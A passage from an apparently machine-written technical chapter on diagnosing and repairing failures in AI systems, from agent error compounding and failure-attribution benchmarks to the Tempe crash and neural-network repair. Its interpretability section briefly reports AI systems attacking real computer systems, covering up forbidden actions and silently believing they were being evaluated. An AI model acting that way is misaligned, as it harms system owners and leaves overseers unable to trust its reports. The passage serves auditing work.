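| Repairs 10% of errors | 0.9% | 83% |
| Repairs 80% of errors | 0.2% | 96% |
| Repairs 80% of errors but spoils 1% of correct steps | 1.19% | 79% |

The last checker does more harm than good because correct steps outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1. Developers therefore need to measure how often a checker spoils correct steps as well as how many errors it catches. A checker that uses the same model that produced the steps may also overlook that model's errors.

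#### Is the error rate constant?

The calculation assumes a constant hazard, so the chance of failing at the next step does not depend on how many steps have already succeeded. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this assumption fitted data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, with length defined as the time a person needs. Under this assumption, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent should then succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated 50 percent success on 59-minute tasks and 80 percent success on 15-minute tasks, which are about a quarter as long.

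Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard in February 2026, after a later analysis had fitted Weibull curves, in which the hazard falls over time if the shape parameter k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports values of k of about 0.6 for AI agents in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. For an agent with a half-life of ten hours, a constant hazard implies 99 percent success on tasks of up to 8.7 minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies it only up to 31 seconds. Ord considers these estimates deeply uncertain, because another curve that fits the data slightly better gives a limit 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does.

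The average risk of failure per step can fall even if agents don't become safer as they work, because attempts at riskier tasks tend to fail earlier and drop out of the average. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10 percent risk per step and the other half a constant 1 percent. The average risk at the first step is 5.5 percent. After 20 steps, most attempts at the risky tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining attempts is 2.2 percent. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

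Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves of the usual kinds cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs provide the missing information. If the hazard is constant within each task, two successes at one length are exactly as likely as one success at double the length, but if it rises, the two shorter successes are more likely because the second half of the longer task is riskier than the first.

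Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no sign of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For the leading models in the older of two data releases, two successes were typically as likely as one success on a task about 1.3 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. The result held for all five of those models when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. It is weaker in the newer release, where it held for three of the five models with enough data, and it disappeared for tasks whose length came from timing people. It also depends on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the data, including the assumption that difficult tasks are equally common at every length. Even if the result were firm, the cause could be that longer tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest. To separate these explanations, researchers need to observe the same task at several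 lengths.

#### Models misled by their own errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had already done this with a simple task. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15. If it had been 99 percent accurate on every turn, 86 percent of its runs would still have been free of errors at that point.

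To find out why, the researchers injected wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. They scored each new addition separately, so an inherited wrong total did not count against the model. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. A model's output becomes part of its later input, so this creates a feedback loop. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record was entirely correct, because of its length. Very large models largely overcame the effect of length but not that of past errors.

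Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected even when every earlier answer was wrong. The problem may therefore be smaller in current models, many of which reason this way, although it also appeared in more realistic agent tasks. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve it, but removing earlier turns from the record helped. The maintenance assistant's developers could pass on only the facts that later steps need, after checking them against the source documents. They should still test the assistant on complete 20-step questions, because testing single steps cannot show whether errors become more likely along the way.

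## Finding which component caused a system failure

When the maintenance assistant gets a complete 20-step question wrong, the log usually contains several questionable steps. Some of them did no harm, and the step that caused the failure may look ordinary, so an engineer who reads the log can only guess at the cause. The engineer can test that guess with component substitution, the reverse of fault injection. The engineer replaces the suspected output with a corrected one, reruns the system from that point and checks whether the result changes.

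### Testing a diagnosis on the shuttle

Suppose a worker pushing a trolley crosses the shuttle's path. The camera channel triggers the brakes too late, and only the ranging channel stops the shuttle. To find out why the camera channel failed, engineers would follow these steps:

1. Record every component's inputs and outputs, with times, software versions and random seeds. The inputs matter because a box that left the detector on time may have reached the tracker late.
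2. Reproduce the failure by feeding the recorded images back in, several times if the result varies.
3. Write down hypotheses. Each one names a component, a moment and the output that the component should have produced.
4. Substitute that output, leaving everything before it unchanged.
5. Rerun everything after it, and also rerun the same stretch without the substitution.
6. Compare the braking times, and check that the outputs in between changed in the way the hypothesis predicts.

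Here the detector missed the worker in five consecutive images, so the tracker dropped the track. The channel brakes in time if the engineers either restore the five boxes or leave them out but keep the track alive by hand. Correcting the speed estimate makes no difference, so the engineers can rule it out. That leaves the detector and the tracker as candidates. The detector made the primary error and the tracker followed its rule exactly, but changing either would have prevented the late braking.

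Recorded images can be used only until the corrected run departs from the original. Once the shuttle brakes earlier than it did in the original run, its camera is no longer where the images were recorded, so the rest of the rerun needs a simulator.

### Correcting a captioning system one component at a time

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) applied substitution to 1,000 images to decide which of the three learned components in an image-captioning system most needed work. A detector scored each image for 1,000 common words. A language model turned the likely words into 500 candidate captions without using the image. A reranker then compared the captions with the image and picked one.

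Nobody had a better version of any component, so the researchers paid people online to simulate one. For the detector, workers added and removed objects and activities in its word list. For the language model, they struck out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, without seeing the image. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The researchers put each correction back into the system, ran the remaining components and asked workers to rate the final captions. When they corrected several components, they worked from first to last, so each later correction started from improved inputs.

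| Correction | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Making the corrections together gained 29.1 percentage points, more than the 27.5 points that their separate gains add up to, probably because a better word list helps more when the reranker can pick out the better captions it makes possible.

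The captions were slightly worse with corrected activities. The drop was only seven images in 1,000, which could be chance, but a correction can make a caption worse because the language model sometimes could not fit the correct activities into a sensible sentence. It produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". Nushi and colleagues conclude that better detection needs to come with a better language model.

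These percentages measure how much each correction helps, not how much each component is to blame. A correction to the last component can make up for errors made anywhere before it. If engineers replaced the shuttle's final braking command with a perfect one, every late stop would disappear, whatever had caused it. Correcting the reranker could also make up for earlier errors, but only by choosing among the captions it received, and for 19.2 percent of images most workers found no good caption in the top ten. Corrections to the language model were limited because workers could delete its bad captions but not write new ones, so its gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence of what a much better language model would achieve.

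The method also assumes that people can read and correct what the components pass to each other. They can do this with word lists and boxes, but not with the long lists of numbers that many networks exchange. The full set of corrections cost $1,850, which is less than months of work on the wrong component would cost. Real improvements to a component will fall short of human corrections, so the researchers suggest also testing the system with only some of the corrections applied.

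### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records:

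| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
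| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as one. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

These wrong labels were so harmful because the path-prediction software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed. Those positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road, whatever it was. Without them, the software treated the woman as a new object after each change and assumed either that she was standing still or that she was travelling along the next lane like a vehicle. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres away from her at 2.6 seconds before impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits, so a correct prediction even then would have been in time.

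At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring harder or more abrupt braking than the software's limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to allow time to check the hazard or for the human operator to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. After the delay, the software would brake fully only if that could still prevent the collision. Full braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

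Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. The software would have started the gentle slowdown a second earlier. Even if it had braked as hard as its limits allowed from that moment, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 miles an hour, because the limits also restricted how quickly the braking could build up.

The operator was supposed to handle emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour. The NTSB found that nothing blocked her view of the pedestrian during the last 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

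Two other safeguards were also missing. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars some months earlier, and the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking active, varying how the woman walked in 20 runs. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. By then, Uber had changed the classification, the path prediction and the emergency braking, so this result cannot show which change prevented the crash.

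An attentive operator, the Volvo's own brakes or better path prediction could each have prevented the death or at least made it less likely. The driving software reported no sensor or system faults during the trip. It discarded the woman's earlier positions and delayed braking, as its engineers had designed it to.

### Which step is responsible in a language-model pipeline

Researchers who study language-model agents call this kind of diagnosis failure attribution, and they usually try to identify the one agent and the one step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake in a failed run as decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If there are several decisive mistakes, the paper attributes the failure to the earliest.

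In this definition, Zhang and colleagues leave everything before the mistake unchanged but correct everything after it. Taken literally, this would make even a harmless early mistake decisive, since correcting it would also correct whatever went wrong afterwards. In a real rerun, later agents can still make new mistakes.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake, the run can still recover until that component misses it, so they attribute the failure to the missed check.

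Suppose the maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure at step 3 and drafts an answer from it at step 5. At step 7, a checker that is supposed to compare the procedure's date with the current register approves the draft. Zhang and colleagues' definition places the fault in the retrieval at step 3, while Chen and colleagues' rule places it in the checker at step 7. Both results are useful to the developers, because repairing the retrieval prevents this error and a repaired checker would also catch outdated procedures that arrive in some other way. If nobody had given the checker that task, Chen and colleagues' rule would also place the fault at step 3, so its result depends on how clearly the developers assigned responsibilities.

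The choice of rule also affects how we score automated methods. Xia, Gao and colleagues found in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) that these methods often wrongly blame agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. Under the rule about checkers, some of those answers might be correct.

### How well automated attribution works

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 agent systems into a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. The researchers then asked language models to find the agent and step responsible by reading the whole log at once, by reading it one step at a time, or by repeatedly splitting it and choosing the half that contained the mistake.

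Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judge that this makes at least 21 percent of its cases impossible to diagnose reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems, with full inputs and a way to rerun each system. In their main test, a model that could search the trace identified the step that caused the failure 30 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 17 percent without the inputs and the description of the system.

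In AgentLocate, a method by Xia and colleagues, one model proposes which agent and step caused the failure, and three evaluators with different instructions review the proposal. The evaluators' votes count in proportion to their stated confidence, and the researchers use the reviews to train the first model further.

| Test | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
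| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Xia and colleagues, AgentLocate's best result | 69.0% | 38.1% |

Only Chen and colleagues' rows are directly comparable with one another, because the groups used different failures, models and rules. AgentLocate's result comes from one part of Who&When, and the percentages imply a test set of 42 failures. With other underlying models, it found the right agent in 38 to 64 percent of cases. Its evaluators also share the judge's underlying model, so they may miss the same errors.

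Stronger models have since replaced all those used in these tests, and may well do better. But some of the labels are unreliable, and a better model cannot fix that. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the labelled failures in Who&When and considered 14 of them uncertain. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans in the same run, and each plan could fail at its own step. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step, and some cases had both problems. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53 percent of the clear cases but only 7 percent of the uncertain ones.

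An attribution method that finds the right step a third of the time is too inaccurate to settle a diagnosis, but it is still a low-effort way to generate hypotheses, provided somebody tests them.

### Testing the hypothesis by intervening

Ma and colleagues built DoVer to carry out such tests automatically. It splits a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan, hypothesizes a mistake in each part, and edits the plan or the instruction that the coordinating agent gave at that point. It then reruns the system from there three times. If at least two runs succeed, DoVer counts the hypothesis as validated. If the agents follow the edited instruction in at least two runs and still make little progress, it counts the hypothesis as refuted. In one refuted case, DoVer had attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a file and instructed it to open the file, which the agent had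 already done.

Between 18 and 28 percent of the reruns succeeded on general assistant tasks, and 49 percent succeeded on mathematics problems. DoVer validated 15 to 35 percent of its hypotheses about the assistant tasks and refuted 14 to 24 percent. The other 29 to 67 percent were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. Some of these cases revealed that the browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. After the researchers fixed both problems, DoVer could repair three of the inconclusive cases.

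Each test requires at least one rerun, so testing every step of a 200-step run three times requires at least 600. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small model to predict which steps would matter most. When it could pick five steps per run, it found 93 percent of the steps with the largest effects on kinds of run it had not seen in training. However, they measured each step's effect by deleting it, so the model finds influential steps, which are not necessarily mistaken.

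### Why a successful rerun does not prove a diagnosis

Language-model agents can succeed on a second attempt without any repair. Suppose the maintenance assistant answers a certain question correctly in 30 percent of its runs. If an engineer edits a step unrelated to the failure, there is still a 22 percent chance that at least two of three reruns will succeed. An engineer who treated that result as confirmation would, on average, wrongly confirm about two of every ten useless edits.

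In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three agent systems on 200 web tasks each and recorded 536 failures. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each with no changes. More than half of the repeats (85 of 162) failed, even though the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero.

Replaying the recorded run up to the suspected step can reproduce a failure more reliably than rerunning the whole system. The system restarts, but whenever it calls a model or a tool, the replay software checks that the request matches the record and returns the recorded reply. From the suspected step on, calls go to the actual models and tools. An unguided rerun from the beginning reproduced the original failure 68 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for replay. Across three attempts per case, full reruns reproduced the failure every time in 41 percent of cases,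 and replay did so in 52 percent.

Replay falls short of 100 percent because everything after the chosen step can still vary. In one case, three runs with identical beginnings produced three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia answered the original request but refused the repeated one. Most failures also came so early that there was little to replay. In runs with at least nine recorded steps to reuse, replay's advantage over a full rerun grew to about 26 percentage points.

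Luan and colleagues then compared ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun without guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Full rerun after the system reflects on its answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Full rerun with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay, then intervention at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay, then intervention at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.2% |

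A set of rules and a language model identify a suspicious step by symptoms such as a broken constraint or repeated actions without progress. The agent then receives an instruction that fits the symptom. Replaying from random steps gave poor results, so replay alone does not explain the improvement. Four in five failures remained, and the experiment used only one underlying model. It also doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of giving better instructions.

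A system may give a correct final answer without finding the evidence for it. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the pages it retrieved did not contain the data. In a full rerun, the system still lacked the data but gave the correct answer, 30 percent, and stated that it had relied on general historical patterns. The automatic scorer counted this as a repair.

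The maintenance assistant's developers can guard against both problems. They can replay the run to the suspected step and continue from there 20 times with the edit and 20 times without it. If 14 runs succeed with the edit and 6 without, the edit probably helps. They should then read the successful runs to check that the assistant found the current procedure. They also need to restore the document store to its state on the day of the failure, because a colleague may since have deleted the superseded procedure, and every rerun would then succeed.

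If an edit fixes a failure, that shows only that the edit helps. For example, telling an assistant to consult a different manual might let it avoid a broken search tool without revealing that the tool is broken. A hypothesis about the cause should therefore predict how the edit will change the system's intermediate steps.

### When one component is the wrong answer

Kästner and colleagues argue that assigning blame also depends on specifications, which learned components lack, because only a specification settles whether an output was right for its input. In one of Nushi and colleagues' examples, the captioning system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for an image with no blender. The detector had listed a blender with a score of only 0.57, the language model used the word in an odd sentence, and the reranker selected that sentence despite the low score. Each component performed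 slightly badly, and better performance by any of them might have prevented the error.

A failure can also result from how two components interact. In one run that Ma and colleagues describe, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click on something that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. Blaming either agent alone misses the obvious repair, which is to let agents reject instructions they cannot carry out.

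The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and lists Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also states that it does not assign fault or blame. Replacing that operator would have achieved little. In the eleven months up to February 2018, Uber had identified 18 other cases of operators breaking its rule against using phones, and the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation that usually works. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator in each car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on.

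Engineers usually make more progress by asking which change would prevent the most failures, and how much work and what side effects it would involve. Suppose the shuttle's engineers have 40 logged cases in which the camera channel braked late. Replacing the detector's boxes with corrected ones prevents 30 of them. Making the tracker keep each track for a second longer prevents 20 of those 30, takes a day to implement and causes three more needless stops a week. The team would probably change the tracker first, even though the detector made the primary errors. Only a better detector would prevent the other ten of those 30, so the engineers would still have to find out what is wrong inside it.

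## Finding and repairing the fault inside a learned component

Suppose the worker was carrying a ladder or something equally large in seven of the ten cases that only a better detector would prevent. Before adding more training images of ladders, the engineers should rule out mistakes in the software and the labels, which are easier to check for and would distort every later analysis. It makes sense to examine the data next and the inside of the network last.

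### Software and settings

The quickest check is to run the ten recordings through the detector on a development machine. If the detector finds the workers, the shuttle is probably loading or resizing the images incorrectly, or running the wrong version of the model.

Mistakes in the training process take longer to find, because many settings may differ between a good run and a bad one. In *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines*, Lourenço, Freire and Shasha (2020) automate the search. Their tool, MLDebugger, looks for a setting that only the bad runs share, then tries new combinations that might rule it out. In their example, two learning algorithms scored 0.9 and 0.8, while a third, gradient boosting, scored 0.2. Gradient boosting seemed to be the cause until the tool ran it with an older version of the software library and the score rose to 0.7. The tool then tried the other two algorithms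 with the newer version, and they scored 0.3 and 0.1. MLDebugger reported the newer version as the cause, although it had tried only four of the six possible combinations with that version. For a large detector, each run could take days.

Other tools compare a training run or program with a list of known mistakes, such as a wrong learning rate or a missing layer. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of these tools identified only 31 percent of known faults on average. This rose to 61 percent when the researchers also accepted alternative fixes that worked just as well. GPT-4 identified 91 percent, though it may have seen some of the real faults in its training data. All these methods look for mistakes that tend to spoil the whole model. The shuttle's detector works well on most people, so a wrong learning rate is an unlikely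 explanation for its trouble with ladders.

### Wrong labels

To find wrong labels, engineers can compare each image's label with the prediction of a model trained without that image. They split the training images into five parts, train on four and predict the fifth, and repeat this until every image has a prediction. Reviewers then check the images for which the model predicts a different label with high confidence. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong, and the method flags 80 percent of the wrong labels and 2 percent of the correct ones. The reviewers check 2,780 images and find 800 wrong labels.

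Deleting the flagged images without review would be dangerous, because models' predictions also differ from correct labels on rare cases. Images of the few workers with ladders might be among the first deleted. The method also misses consistent labeling mistakes. If annotators never drew boxes around people behind ladders, the models will learn to leave those people out, and their predictions will match the labels.

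### Discovering weak slices

Seven cases are too few to establish that ladders are the problem. Automatic slice discovery searches a larger set of images for groups with a high error rate, including groups that nobody thought to define:

1. Run the detector on labelled images from outside the training set, and record which people it misses.
2. Convert the picture of each person into a list of numbers, using a separate network that gives similar pictures similar numbers.
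3. Cluster the people so that each group contains similar pictures with similar outcomes.
4. Describe the worst groups in words. A model trained on captioned pictures can suggest phrases such as "person carrying a ladder".
5. Collect new images that fit the description and measure the miss rate on them.

The last step matters because a search through many groups will turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose the detector misses 2 percent of people in single images, and the engineers divide 20,000 people into 500 groups of 40. Even if every group were equally difficult, about four would have a miss rate of 10 percent or more. Using the outcomes to form the groups makes such chance results more common.

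Slice discovery cannot find a weakness unless the labelled images include examples of it. It also depends on which images the separate network treats as similar. If that network groups images by background, the images of people with ladders will be scattered over many groups.

### Testing for spurious cues

Confirming a slice does not explain why the detector misses people in it. Perhaps nearly everyone in the training images wore a reflective vest, and the detector learned the shortcut of relying on vests, which ladders partly hide. Some explanation methods highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, but a highlighted chest does not show whether the detector used the vest or the body under it. The National Academies call such methods labour-intensive "data debuggers" and list practical ways of detecting shortcuts as an open research problem.

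The engineers can test this particular shortcut by photographing the same people in four ways, 100 times each:

| | Vest visible | No vest visible |
|---|---|---|
| No ladder | 1 miss | 2 misses |
| Ladder | 24 misses | 26 misses |

With these results, the vest makes almost no difference, and the team can concentrate on ladders.

### Tracing an output to training examples

Data attribution estimates which training examples drove a particular output. The direct way is to remove one example, retrain and compare, but for 100,000 images that would mean training the detector 100,000 times. Influence functions approximate the result without retraining:

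```
change in loss on x after removing z ≈ (1/n) × g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)
```

Here z is the training example, x is the case under investigation and n is the number of training examples. The gradients g(x) and g(z) describe how the loss on x and the loss on z change with small adjustments to the network's weights. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. A negative result means that removing z would reduce the loss on x.

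If the component misses a worker with a ladder, the most harmful training examples might be pictures of ladders leaning against walls, correctly labelled as containing no person. That would suggest adding pictures of people with ladders to the training data rather than deleting the pictures of walls. The formula can rank only images already in the training data, so it cannot directly identify the missing ones.

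The approximation works well for simple models whose loss has a single minimum that training reaches. In deep networks, training usually stops short of a minimum, and the loss is nearly flat in many directions, so H may have no inverse or one with enormous entries. Engineers usually add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature, but the ranking can depend on the constant they choose. Suppose image A's gradient lies in a direction with curvature 1 and image B's in a direction with curvature 0.001, and their products with the missed case's gradient are 10 and 0.5. Without damping, their scores are 10 and 500 (before dividing by n), so B ranks higher. With damping of 0.1, the scores are 9.1 and 5.0, and A ranks higher.

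Even retraining without an image gives a noisy measure of that image's effect, because a new random seed can change an output more than removing the image does. A better test is to remove the few hundred highest-ranked images together, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from removing the same number of randomly chosen images.

### Ranking neurons and weights

Debugging tools for conventional software rank lines of code as more suspicious if they run often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, apply this idea to a network's neurons. For every neuron in the hidden layers, they count how often it is active when the network is right and when it is wrong. Two of their three suspiciousness scores are:

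```
Tarantula = (a/F) / (a/F + b/S)
Ochiai    = a / √(F × (a + b))
```

Tarantula and Ochiai both score how suspicious a neuron is from how often it is active in failures and in successes. Suppose there are 100 failures and 900 successes. A neuron that is active in 60 failures and 90 successes scores 0.86 on Tarantula and 0.49 on Ochiai. One that is active in 10 failures and 1 success scores 0.99 on Tarantula and 0.30 on Ochiai, so the two measures disagree about which neuron is more suspicious. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found such disagreements in trained networks. Tarantula selected a distinct set of neurons, particularly in networks designed for images, while Ochiai and another measure, Barinel, often selected the same ones.

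Eniser and colleagues also altered images slightly to activate the suspicious neurons, and the networks misclassified many of the altered images. This shows that the suspicious neurons affect the output, but healthy neurons do too. A neuron that responded correctly to ladders would look suspicious because the detector often fails when there is a ladder.

Arachne, a repair method, gives each weight two scores. Forward impact measures how strongly the weight affects the output, and gradient loss measures how much it contributes to the errors. Arachne selects the weights that no other weight beats on both scores, then searches for better values for them. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes a method that uses the same two scores but considers only the last layer to keep the search small, so where the fault appears to be depends partly on that restriction.

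#### Does a fault have a location?

*RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) combines Arachne's scores with a measure of how neurons behave on inputs the model classifies correctly and incorrectly. The researchers tested it on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that classifies images. They compared it with a variant of Arachne that could select any number of weights. When each method changed 944 weights, they scored 0.91 and 0.92 on one dataset, on a scale that rises with repaired errors and falls with new ones. Changing 944 random weights scored 0.25. But the two methods often selected different weights, with a median overlap of 0.13 across all settings, where 1 would mean identical sets.

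The choice of which weights to edit matters, but many choices work. If the detector gives a worker with a ladder a score of 0.4 and needs 0.5 to report a person, many different weight changes could add the missing 0.1. As with edits to a failed run, a successful edit does not show that the edited weights contained the fault. In the shuttle, the fault is still the gap in the training data.

### What interpretability offers a debugger

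Interpretability research tries to explain what a network's internal activity represents. A full explanation would give engineers something close to readable source code, but two leading teams have turned to more immediate goals. Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours work that can help safety within 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason given in the update is a growing need for root-cause analysis, after incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

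Tools that translate internal activity into text look the most useful for debugging. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to describe the internal activity of the model being studied, and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. The method helped auditors diagnose safety-relevant behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It also revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic builds production monitors on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

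The maintenance assistant's developers could use a tool like this when the assistant presents a superseded procedure as current. If the description of its internal activity mentions an outdated document, the information was probably present but did not affect the answer. The developers could then change the date in the document and check whether the description and the answer change. They would need access to the model's internal activity, which commercial providers rarely give. This tool works only on language models, so it would not help with the shuttle's detector.

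### Comparing repairs

A repair may fix the known errors without fixing similar ones, and it may spoil outputs that used to be right. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) measures all three effects for a network that reads handwritten digits but does badly in artificial fog. Each repair used 100 clear digits, their fogged versions and blends between the two:

| Repair | Accuracy on repair cases | Other fogged digits | Clear digits |
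|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.5% | 96.5% |
| Further training, learning rate 0.01 | 100% | 79.5% | 93.3% |
| Further training, learning rate 0.05 | 100% | 57.2% | 65.1% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 69.8% | 32.4% | 96.1% |
| Provable repair | 100% | 62.4% | 94.1% |

Further training on new data gave the best result in fog, but a poorly chosen learning rate ruined the network's performance on clear digits. This experiment trained only on the repair cases, but developers would normally mix new images with the old ones, which should protect existing behaviour better. For the shuttle, the natural first choice is to collect pictures of people with large objects and retrain on the old and new images together, because this addresses the cause.

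The constrained fine-tuning in the table changed a single layer, penalised large changes and stopped when accuracy on held-back cases began to fall. It did little damage but also repaired little.

#### Provable repair

Provable repair guarantees correct outputs for every input in a stated region. The method fixes which neurons are active for each input, so that the outputs change in proportion to the changes in one layer's weights. The region then splits into pieces on which the network is linear, and checking the corners of each piece is enough. The requirement becomes a set of linear inequalities, and a standard solver finds the smallest change that satisfies them or proves that none exists.

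In one experiment, researchers repaired a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The repaired network satisfied a safety rule at every point on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations elsewhere and introduced no errors among 5,466 outputs that had been correct, though by the zero-failure bound that sample is still compatible with about 1 new error in 1,800. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected 5,250 violations but made 650 correct outputs wrong. Constrained fine-tuning of either of the last two layers corrected all the violations and made fewer than 1 percent of the correct outputs wrong, but the network then made more errors on the ten slices than it had before fine-tuning.

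The difficulty is specifying the region of inputs to repair. Although the aircraft network has only five inputs, the method could handle only two dimensions at a time. Nobody can write down the region that contains every image of a person with a ladder. A region is easier to specify when the inputs are named attributes. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, aim for consistent outputs when only a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, changes. Their repair generalised to as much as 93 percent of the input space.

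#### Editing weights

RepTran's repairs corrected an average of 74.7 percent of unseen images with the targeted kind of error, against 17.1 percent for the original Arachne. They also introduced errors on 1.5 percent of the images that the network used to get right, against 0.2 percent for Arachne. Correct images greatly outnumber the targeted errors, so a repair can introduce more errors than it fixes, though Ishimoto and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable. In RepTran's best case, the percentages imply that it corrected 20 of 21 targeted errors and introduced about 80 new ones. In the case with the most damage, it corrected about 12 of 13 and introduced about 490. A safety engineer would be unlikely to accept either result, even though the edits may also have corrected some errors outside the target group.

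Methods such as ROME and MEND edit a language model so that it gives a new answer to a particular prompt. If a torque value changes, the developers of a maintenance assistant would do better to correct the document the assistant retrieves, because they can inspect and undo that correction.

#### A rule outside the model

The developers can also leave the model unchanged and have a conventional program check each procedure against the current register. Suppose they replay 1,000 logged questions, 40 of which produced a superseded procedure. The program blocks 39 of the 40, missing one because of a wrong entry in the register. It also blocks 6 valid answers because their procedures are missing from the register. The check does not repair the model, but it will also catch a procedure that becomes outdated next month. The shuttle has no equally simple check for ladders, because recognising a person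 behind a ladder requires another learned component.

### Regressions behind a better average

Suppose the shuttle's team retrains the detector with 3,000 new images of people carrying large objects. It then runs the old and new versions on the same 100,000 simulated encounters:

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 99,890 | 24 |
| Old version misses | 50 | 36 |

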